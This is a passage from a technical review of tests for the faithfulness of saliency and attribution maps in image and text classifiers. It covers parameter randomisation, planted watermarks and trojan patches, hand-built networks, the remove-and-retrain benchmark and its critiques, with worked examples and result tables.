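where μ stands for a patch's mean, σ² for its variance, σ_AB for the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two patches of unrelated noise have zero covariance, which makes the second factor tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance isn't negative, no map can do better on this test than one whose patches are uncorrelated. Gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

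Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. If every activation in one group of neurons is at least ten times every activation in another group of the same size, random weights let the weaker group contribute more than the stronger one only about 3% of the time, according to a theorem in the same paper. Some architectures contain skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in a network of this type, the outputs for its 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have misdescribed the network.

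Preprocessing also affects the test's results. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, showing that their method passes when the test keeps the signs of the attributions. These criticisms are compatible with the principle that explanations should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that its similarity scores should not be used to rank methods.

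Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image to remove much of the random variation before comparing them. As Binder's argument predicts, gradient-based methods did worse with less noise. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging works as intended, noise accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference between methods, and most of the difference Adebayo and colleagues saw has some other cause.

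Their efficient version drops the similarity measure. It sorts the attribution scores into a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy ξ, and reports the relative increase after every layer has been randomised:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A random network should give a more disordered map, so a higher score is better. A method that outputs pure noise gains nothing, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomization. No method came out ahead across all the datasets and networks, and none reached the disorder of a fully random map. The histogram records how many pixels have each attribution value but not where they are, so the entropy would stay the same if a map moved all its credit from a bird's head to its feet.

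### Making one region the only usable signal

A planted answer can reveal more than a randomisation test because it can show that a map is wrong about a particular model, but the experimenter must prove that the model uses what was planted. In one earlier dataset of dogs and birds, each animal always appeared against its own kind of background, and the designers assumed that networks would rely on the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on this dataset and found that the network could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been faithful.

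Zhou and colleagues closed this loophole by making the original content useless for prediction. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, with equal probability. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, dimming the centre or shifting the colours in a stripe. The species no longer predicted the label, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 scored above 95% on the test photographs. With 200 photographs in each test, the probability of reaching that score by luck is below one in 10⁴⁰.

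The measure is the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the region where an alteration could appear. Zhou and colleagues count that region even for unaltered photographs, because a missing watermark is also evidence. The share should be close to 100% however large the region is, but none of the five methods reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image.

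MIT News covered these results in *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, which reported that most methods barely reached "a random baseline level of 50 percent" and that some fell below it in some instances. In the paper, however, the random level depends on how much of the image the region covers. A map of random values puts 40% of its attribution in a region that covers 40% of the image. By that standard, SHAP's 69% is 1.7 times the random level, while a method that put 45% of its attribution in a region covering 60% of the image would be worse than random. The evidence that methods fall short of 100% is much stronger than the evidence that they fail to beat chance.

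Requiring a faithful map to give the planted region 100% of the credit is slightly too strict. High accuracy proves that the region decides the predicted class, but attribution methods explain the output score, which can vary without changing the class. For example, a network could compute the score f = w + 0.9b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b is some property of the bird's plumage between −1 and 1. If it predicts "positive" whenever f is above zero, it is always right, because the plumage can never outweigh the watermark. Yet at b = 1 a faithful map would give the plumage 47% of the credit. Training discourages such a network, since the plumage only makes its confidence less reliable, so the plumage's real share is probably small, but it can't be measured from accuracy alone.

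Other parts of the experiment don't depend on the exact target. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so attribution in the altered region should grow. It clearly grew for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was slight or noisy for other combinations of method and alteration. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence, even though either is enough to determine the label.

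Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, or 10.3% on average over eleven training runs.

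In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the rest were uninformative. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. Here too, information about an article may have spread to neighbouring positions before the attention step. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words and then classify from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, nearly all of these models selected almost exactly the right words, so the task itself was solvable.

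### Rules that involve several objects

A rule based on a single watermark is easy to explain. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested rules with more parts in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Their images are black squares, 64 pixels on a side, that may contain a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. A simple rule might be "answer 1 if the large box is present". A complex rule might use the small box when the large box is present and the letter when it is not.

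Each network was tested separately on every combination of objects that its rule covered, to check what it had learned. Because these images can differ by a single object, a network that relied on the wrong object would fail on some combinations. Accuracy was 100% for every combination under the simple rules and at least 90% under the complex ones. This is better evidence that the networks learned their rules than one overall accuracy figure, although a network that is wrong on a tenth of the images for some combination doesn't follow its rule exactly.

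Kim and colleagues count a map as successful if more than half of its attribution falls on the objects that the rule uses. Under the simple rules, most methods met this standard on average, but the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and two related methods did not. Scores fell when the image included irrelevant objects, even though the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, one variant of LRP was the only method that succeeded on every combination for at least one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the study, highlighted nearly every object, so its maps looked alike even for networks that followed different rules.

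A method can miss the 50% mark and still score well above chance. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so a random map would place about 2.4% of its attribution there. A map that placed 30% there would fail the test despite scoring twelve times as high as the random map. It is a more serious failure when irrelevant objects receive more attribution than relevant ones, which happened in most combinations for many pairs of method and complex rule.

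Some of those failures are open to dispute, because a complex rule doesn't always have a single correct explanation. Take this rule from the study:

- If the large box is present, answer 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, answer 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A.

For an image with both boxes and a B, Kim and colleagues' answer key credits both boxes and treats the letter as irrelevant. But removing the large box has no effect on the answer, which stays 1 because the B then determines it. The letter is also relevant by the logical definition that Marques-Silva and Huang use, because the small box and the B together guarantee the answer and neither does so alone. A map that credited the small box and the letter would therefore lose points even though it is defensible. Some images don't have this ambiguity. With the large box and a B but no small box,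 removing the large box flips the answer and removing the letter does nothing. Nearly all the methods scored worst on those images, mostly because they credited the letter.

### Networks built so that the answer is known

Training a network always leaves some doubt about what it has learned, even when its accuracy is perfect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution maps against the intended answer would have penalised a faithful method for ignoring the centre.

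One way to remove the doubt is to cut connections inside the network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and gave each its own classifier head, the final part of the network that turns image features into class scores. No signal can pass from one photograph to another's head. When a method explains the output for the top-left photograph, any attribution to the other three is therefore wrong, whatever the network learned. A map that spread attribution evenly across the grid would put 25% in the correct quarter.

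Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion, which slides a small patch over the image and records the change in output, also did well because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. When Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid before it weights the activations, so it can't distinguish between two photographs of the same class. RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, also attributed the output to disconnected photographs, because pixels in the same mask share credit for the result.

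Grad-CAM passed the 2018 parameter test but credits pixels that cannot affect the output. Even so, a map that split its credit evenly between the two dogs would put 50% in the correct quarter, twice the random level. The near-perfect scores of gradient methods are also limited evidence, because the test doesn't measure how a method ranks pixels within the connected photograph. A method could give zero gradients everywhere else and still reverse the ranking inside that photograph. On an ordinary grid, where one head receives all four photographs, gradient-based maps of the input pixels were nearly as likely to put positive credit outside the correct quarter as inside it, but there the other photographs can influence the output.

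Zhang and colleagues went further and set every weight by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and reports which colour is most common. For a target colour (R, G, B), three small groups of units each output 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches, and the detector combines them as

C = max(0, I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

which is 1 only if all three match. Every coloured pixel therefore counts equally, and the background doesn't count at all. The test compares each map with this known answer, using a score that combines how much of the map's credit is deserved with how many of the deserving pixels it finds. Methods pass at 0.5.

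Integrated Gradients passed with the correct baseline, the background's dark grey (20, 20, 20), and failed with black (0, 0, 0), which many applications use by default. A background pixel cannot receive credit with the grey baseline because its distance from the baseline is zero, but it can with the black one, where the distance is 20 in each colour channel. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, identified the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, and failed when Zhang and colleagues scored positive and negative contributions separately.

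These failures are certain, unlike failures on trained networks, but they come from an unusual network. A detector that responds to one exact colour out of 16.7 million has constant output almost everywhere, and few trained networks behave like that. Zhang and colleagues accept that their design doesn't fully resemble a trained network and present it as a check that a general-purpose method ought to pass.

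They also used the known answer to check the deletion and insertion tests themselves. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. They then made the network react unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might react to unfamiliar inputs. The correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, so the insertion test had become useless for telling good methods from bad ones.

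### Losing to a blank map

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an answer the attacker chose. A small patch pasted onto any photograph might make the network report a particular object. Researchers can easily check whether the network uses the patch, because its answer changes when the patch appears. All of the 16 attribution methods except occlusion usually produced maps that were further from the patch's true location than a blank map, which gives every pixel a score of zero.

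Losing to a blank map is not necessarily worse than losing to chance, because the comparison is different. The measure is the average difference per pixel between the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. If the patch covers 5% of the image, the blank map has an error of 0.05 because it is wrong only on the patch. Any other map lowers that error by the attribution it puts on the patch and raises it by the attribution it puts elsewhere. It therefore beats the blank map only if more than half of its total attribution falls on the patch, the same 50% standard Kim and colleagues use.

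A map that marks a random 5% of pixels has an expected error of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 by this measure, nearly twice that of the blank map. A method that puts 45% of its attribution on the patch, nine times the random share, still scores worse than the blank map. Beating the blank map gets harder as the patch gets smaller.

A blank map is therefore an unfair baseline for testing whether a method ranks pixels better than chance, because it doesn't rank pixels at all and would do no better than a random order on a deletion test. It is a reasonable baseline for someone who looks at the heat map to find the trigger, since most of what they see in a map that scores worse than a blank one is misleading. Casper and colleagues showed that most of the methods spread more than half of their attribution over irrelevant pixels, but not that any method scored worse than random.

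### Visible features and learned features

A map can highlight a planted watermark because the network relies on it or just because watermarks have sharp, bright edges. To separate these explanations, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

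They then tested every network on all three versions. The scores below give the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

| Training photographs | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
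| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they had clearly been using it, and their maps should differ from those of the other networks. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, which gives 1 for an even map. For all five methods, this ratio rose sharply whenever the test photograph carried a watermark, regardless of the network being explained. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while its role in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge filter produced similar images.

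When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark received much less attribution. This is the expected result for methods that multiply by the pixel's value, since a white watermark has the highest possible value on the usual scale.

A bright watermark in a saliency map often did not mean that the network had learned a shortcut. It is less clear whether the maps were unfaithful, because a network can respond to a watermark that was absent from its training data. The bottom row of the table suggests that this happened, since those networks lost five points when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. Networks trained with watermarks on half the photographs may also use the watermark's pixels to cancel out its effect. Highlighting the watermark could therefore be partly correct in all three cases, even though the network had learned to treat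 it as a sign of a dog in only one.

Photographs without the watermark give a cleaner test. For the networks in the top row, an empty corner was evidence for a cat, just as a watermark was evidence for a dog, so the corner should have received extra attribution either way. On unmarked photographs the ratio stayed close to 1, the value for a map that spreads attribution evenly, so a user could not have learned from those maps that the missing watermark had counted towards "cat".

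## Tests that remove features and retrain the model

Erasing parts of a photograph can distort a removal test because the network wasn't trained on such inputs. One way to avoid this is to train a new network on partly erased photographs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on this idea, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Three widely used attribution methods did worse than random on it. Researchers still disagree about how much of that result is due to the methods and how much is due to the benchmark.

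### How ROAR works

The experimenter starts with a trained classifier and an attribution method, and then:

1. computes attribution scores for every training and test image and ranks the pixels in each one;
2. replaces a fixed share of the pixels, from the highest score down, with the average colour;
3. trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images;
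4. repeats the training five times and averages the results.

If the method has found the pixels that matter, the new network has little left to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates a better method. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet (everyday photographs), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They compared the methods with a random ranking and the Sobel edge filter.

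ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.68% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the original drop.

Skipping retraining can make a bad ranking look useful. Hooker and colleagues showed this on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

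### Worse than random on three datasets

These are the accuracies, in percent, after removal of 90% of the pixels and retraining:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
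| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy by about six points, while removing a random 90% lowered it by more than 28. Across all datasets and removal levels, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random in 42 of 45 comparisons. Accuracy varied little between training runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The three exceptions were for Guided Backpropagation with 10% of the pixels removed, where it beat random by between 0.4 and 1.6 points on each dataset. Hooker and colleagues do not mention these exceptions when they write that all three methods did worse than random at every removal level on every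 dataset.

The two successful methods in the table compute gradients for 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the two methods give nearly the same result when the average gradient is close to zero. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did even worse than a single gradient. On Birdsnap it left accuracy at 65.02%, less than two points below the accuracy on unmodified photographs.

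To find out why squaring helps, Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods without adding noise or averaging. All three then did slightly better than random. Squaring changes the ranking only by removing signs, so a pixel that scores −3 moves ahead of one that scores 2. Hooker and colleagues suggested that pixels with negative scores might be as important to a prediction as pixels with positive scores.

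### Pixels with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result on three smaller datasets but attributed it to the benchmark. ROAR removes pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with negative scores last. A negative score means that a pixel counted against the predicted class, often because it is evidence for another class. A new network can learn a lot from such pixels.

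Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of each of ten bird species. A black cap appears on 80 birds of species A, on 20 of species B and on none of the other species. A network that treats the cap as evidence for A will give it a positive score in photographs of A and a negative one in photographs of B. ROAR then erases the cap from the A photographs and leaves it in the B photographs. The share of visible caps that belong to B rises from 20% to 100%, and the information the cap carries about whether a bird is a B rises from about 0.007 to 0.07 bits. Cai and colleagues derive a general version of this increase for features that two classes share.

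Negative scores can fall even on parts of the object that support the correct class. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then turns these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Suppose that without some feature the raw scores for kite, hawk and owl are all 0, so each class has a probability of 1/3. The feature adds 1 to the kite's raw score, 2 to the hawk's and nothing to the owl's. The kite's probability is now

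e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.24

The feature supports "kite", but it supports "hawk" more, so its contribution to the kite's probability is negative. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens whenever

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)]

where ξ_y is the feature's contribution to the raw score of class y, and the average on the right runs over the other classes k, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. In the example, 2.72 lies between 1 and 4.19.

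A negative score is faithful here because removing the feature would raise the kite's probability from 0.24 to 0.33. ROAR still leaves the feature in place, so the new network can use it. Softmax causes this problem only for methods that explain the probability. Methods that explain the raw score avoid it but can still give negative scores to evidence for other classes.

### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

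Removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves the lowest-scored tenth. The reverse test, keep-and-retrain, leaves the highest-scored tenth, and higher accuracy is better. Cai and colleagues ran both on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10), with these accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and method | Lowest-scored tenth (ROAR) | Highest-scored tenth | Random tenth |
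|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 78.62 |
| MNIST, SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 78.62 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 78.62 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 74.05 | 72.58 | 63.34 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 63.34 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 63.34 |
| STL10, gradient | 62.16 | 60.42 | 60.19 |
| STL10, SmoothGrad | 65.85 | 62.71 | 60.19 |
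| STL10, Integrated Gradients | 60.66 | 71.99 | 60.19 |

The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of the pixels were usually both more informative than a random tenth. Random removal discards most of both the strongly positive and the strongly negative pixels, whereas ROAR keeps the strongly negative ones. Hooker and colleagues had found the same pattern but did not comment on it. On Birdsnap, models retrained on only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest reached 62.64% accuracy, compared with 60.30% for the tenth it scored lowest and about 38% for a random tenth.

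One remedy is to remove pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores. The original study had already done this in effect by squaring the scores, which moved the results from below random to slightly above it. This is good evidence that the signs caused the below-random results, but it leaves the basic methods with only a small advantage over random ranking.

Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain, which the original study had dismissed because it hardly distinguished one method from another. They reply that the original comparison mixed signed scores with scores that are never negative, such as VarGrad's. The sign problem hurts only the signed methods, so it exaggerated the differences between methods under ROAR and made keep-and-retrain seem worse at distinguishing them by comparison.

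If the signs mean what users expect, the highest-scored tenth should support better accuracy than the lowest-scored tenth. Integrated Gradients passed this test on all three datasets, but the gradient and SmoothGrad failed it on CIFAR-10 and STL10. This makes sense because a gradient's sign only shows whether a brighter pixel would raise the output. A dark pixel in a bird's eye can have a negative gradient because its darkness supports the prediction. The sign of an Integrated Gradients score refers instead to the change from the baseline to the actual pixel.

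### What the repaired tests still find

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues also tried adjusting the existing network. In the fastest version, they freeze everything except the final classification layer and train that layer on a tenth of the images for a tenth of the usual time, which is about 100 times faster. They run this test in two ways, keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores in one and removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign in the other. They then plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed and measure the area between the two curves. A random ranking scores zero, and a good ranking scores well above that.

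The AAAI 2026 version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai and colleagues, reports these areas for two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin. Swin is a transformer, so it uses attention steps instead of the convolutions in ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
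| Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients over many baselines) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The gradient's −5.02 on Swin corresponds to an average gap of about 5.6 percentage points in the wrong direction over the nine removal levels. The sign problem can explain only part of this, because the gradient did worse than random at all nine levels when the test kept the pixels with high signed scores, and still did worse at eight when the test removed pixels by the absolute size of their scores alone.

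A combined score can hide a failure. On ResNet-50, the gradient has a positive area only because it did well when the test removed pixels by the size of their scores. Keeping its highest-scored pixels gave lower accuracy than keeping random ones at eight of the nine removal levels. With 30% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 40.69%, compared with 48.96% for random.

Integrated Gradients performed close to random on Swin. Keeping the pixels it ranked highest gave accuracies 2 to 7 points above keeping random ones, but removing the pixels with the largest scores lowered accuracy about as much as removing random pixels. Cai and colleagues suggest that saturation and cancelling effects along the integration path may be the cause. Adding noise, which moves the calculation off the straight integration path, raised the score to 30.05, almost the same as on ResNet-50.

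Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had already found a worse-than-random result that was not due to the signs of the gradients. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, retrained one network on the top-ranked pixels and another on the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives an average difference of zero. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the networks saw less than 40% of the pixels, which means that pixels with small gradients were more useful than pixels with large ones.

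The result depended on the network. A small network without convolutions had positive differences on photographs of house numbers but was no better than random on pictures of clothing. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs did much better, and training them to resist larger changes made the differences more positive. Shah and colleagues report broadly similar results without retraining, though these were less consistent across architectures, so retraining alone probably did not produce the negative differences.

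Shah and colleagues looked for a cause using images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a meaningless pattern. Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the meaningless block was blanked out. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit always appeared at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

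Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient marks places where useful features appear in other images as well as in the current one. For a simplified version with a very wide network, they prove that a classifier can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear and zero gradients everywhere else. This explains how a gradient can fail to pick out the right block, but not why the difference would be negative, since a ranking that treats all the possible positions equally should still do no worse than random.

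### The shape of the removed region

The shape or position of the erased region can reveal the answer even if the erased pixels carry no information. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A faithful map marks the object, the experimenter covers it with a grey patch, and the new network learns to answer from the patch's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad ROAR score even though it is faithful.

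Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak by training a network on the masks alone, which record only whether each pixel was removed. On CIFAR-10, masks from one version of Integrated Gradients were enough for an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with about 85% for full images. They separate the sources of information with an identity:

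I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I measures shared information, C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The first term on the right is the one ROAR is meant to measure, namely what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third offsets it, but falls to zero when a network can recover the mask from the image, as it easily can with a uniform fill colour.

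Random masks contain no information about the class, so the leak puts real attribution methods at a disadvantage against random when the test removes important pixels and at an advantage when it keeps them. Keep-and-retrain solves the sign problem but may overstate how well every method does against random. Some of the accuracy from the informative top and bottom tenths in the earlier table could come from mask shapes.

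Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, weighting each of the four that share a side by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12, then adds a little noise. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, it solves for them together. The rankings of eight attribution methods under the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a uniform fill and 0.61 with ROAD. With the uniform fill, one noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family when the test removed important pixels and the best when it kept them, but with ROAD it was the best in both cases.

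Retraining also had much less effect on the ranking of attribution methods with the new fill. The rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step and cut the computing time by about 99%. The rankings compare attribution methods with one another, so these correlations do not show which methods beat random.

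Cai and colleagues object that changing the fill creates a different mismatch, because Integrated Gradients explains the change in the model's output from a particular baseline, and a test that replaces the removed features with something else measures a different change. They also criticise *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), another revision of ROAR, for altering the images with a generative model, because the experimenter loses precise control over what changes.

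Removing a compact block of pixels lowers retrained accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, even when both are chosen at random. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared the two on photographs of 200 bird species. With 50% of each image removed, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed one rectangle. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 61.95% and 5.33%. An attribution method could therefore beat the usual random baseline by a wide margin just by producing smoother maps.

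Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about what the network does, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Across unblurred methods, a simple measure of how much neighbouring attribution scores differ accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

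This casts doubt on the strong results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues had noticed. The keep-and-retrain results from the same study add to the doubt. On ImageNet, a model retrained on only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest reached 63.25% accuracy, no better than the 63.60% for a random tenth. Integrated Gradients, which did poorly under ROAR, reached 70.38%. Finding whole objects may still be an achievement, but a fair test would compare the method with random regions as compact as the ones it removes.

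### The original model or the data

Attribution scores describe the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained one. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised this objection and asked what would happen to a faithful map of a network that relied on a stray mark in the corner of each image.

Such a map can score worse than random. Suppose a watermark predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and a handwritten digit predicts it every time, but the network has learned to use only the watermark. Each ranking removes one of the two features from every image:

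| Ranking | What the new network can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: watermark first | Digit | 100% |
| Random | Digit in half the images, watermark in the rest | 95% |
| Unfaithful: digit first | Watermark | 90% |

ROAR gives a better score when the retrained model is less accurate, so it ranks the faithful ranking last. The unfaithful one comes first because it identifies the most useful feature in the data. Song and colleagues prove more generally that a map that contains no information about the network can get a better ROAR score than one that does.

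Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. They expected a sudden drop at that point to reveal the redundancy, and tested several removal levels partly for this reason. They also warned that when a model uses only a few of its features, a random ranking can appear better than the best possible one. They thought deep networks were safe from this problem because they can use all their inputs. This is too optimistic, because a network can ignore an informative feature even when its design doesn't force it to, as Zhang and colleagues' network ignored the objects in the centre.

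One way to deal with redundancy is to compute new attribution scores after each round of removal and retraining, so that a feature the first network ignored can receive a higher score once a later network uses it. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applies this method, called Recursive ROAR, to text. However, most of the scores then describe the retrained networks instead of the original. Training only the final layer, as Cai and colleagues do, keeps the network closer to the original because the frozen layers still respond to the same features.

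Researchers still rely on ROAR despite these problems. Sarpong and Commey rate it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to support a new method. Removing half the pixels from CIFAR-10 images lowered the retrained model's accuracy to about 30%, well below the figures for competing methods. Blurring the competitors' maps to the same smoothness and rerunning the test would show how much of that lead comes from the shape of the removed regions.

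## Tests that delete or insert parts of an image without retraining

An older approach than ROAR takes much less computation because it keeps the original network, but it shows that network images unlike its training data. A map can score worse than random on such a test even when its ranking of the pixels is sound. The usual causes are the values used to replace the removed pixels and the way those pixels are arranged.

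### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion

Early versions of the test used binary images, where the only way to remove a pixel is to flip it to its other value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs, where a removed pixel can become almost anything. They worked through each image in 9 × 9 blocks, from the most important to the least, and replaced every pixel in a block with random noise, as *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) describes. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve:

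AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], with k from 0 to L

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. A large value means that the output fell early. They plotted each method's curve relative to a random order, so the random baseline is as old as the test on photographs. LRP beat the gradient and deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation, on three large collections of photographs. Several members of the team had also helped to invent LRP.

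Petsiuk and colleagues later chose a different fill for each of their two tests. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas create misleading evidence. For instance, an oval piece of photograph on a grey background can look like a balloon. These reasons are sensible, but the two scores therefore differ in the fill as well as in whether pixels are removed or added.

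### Scattered and compact removals

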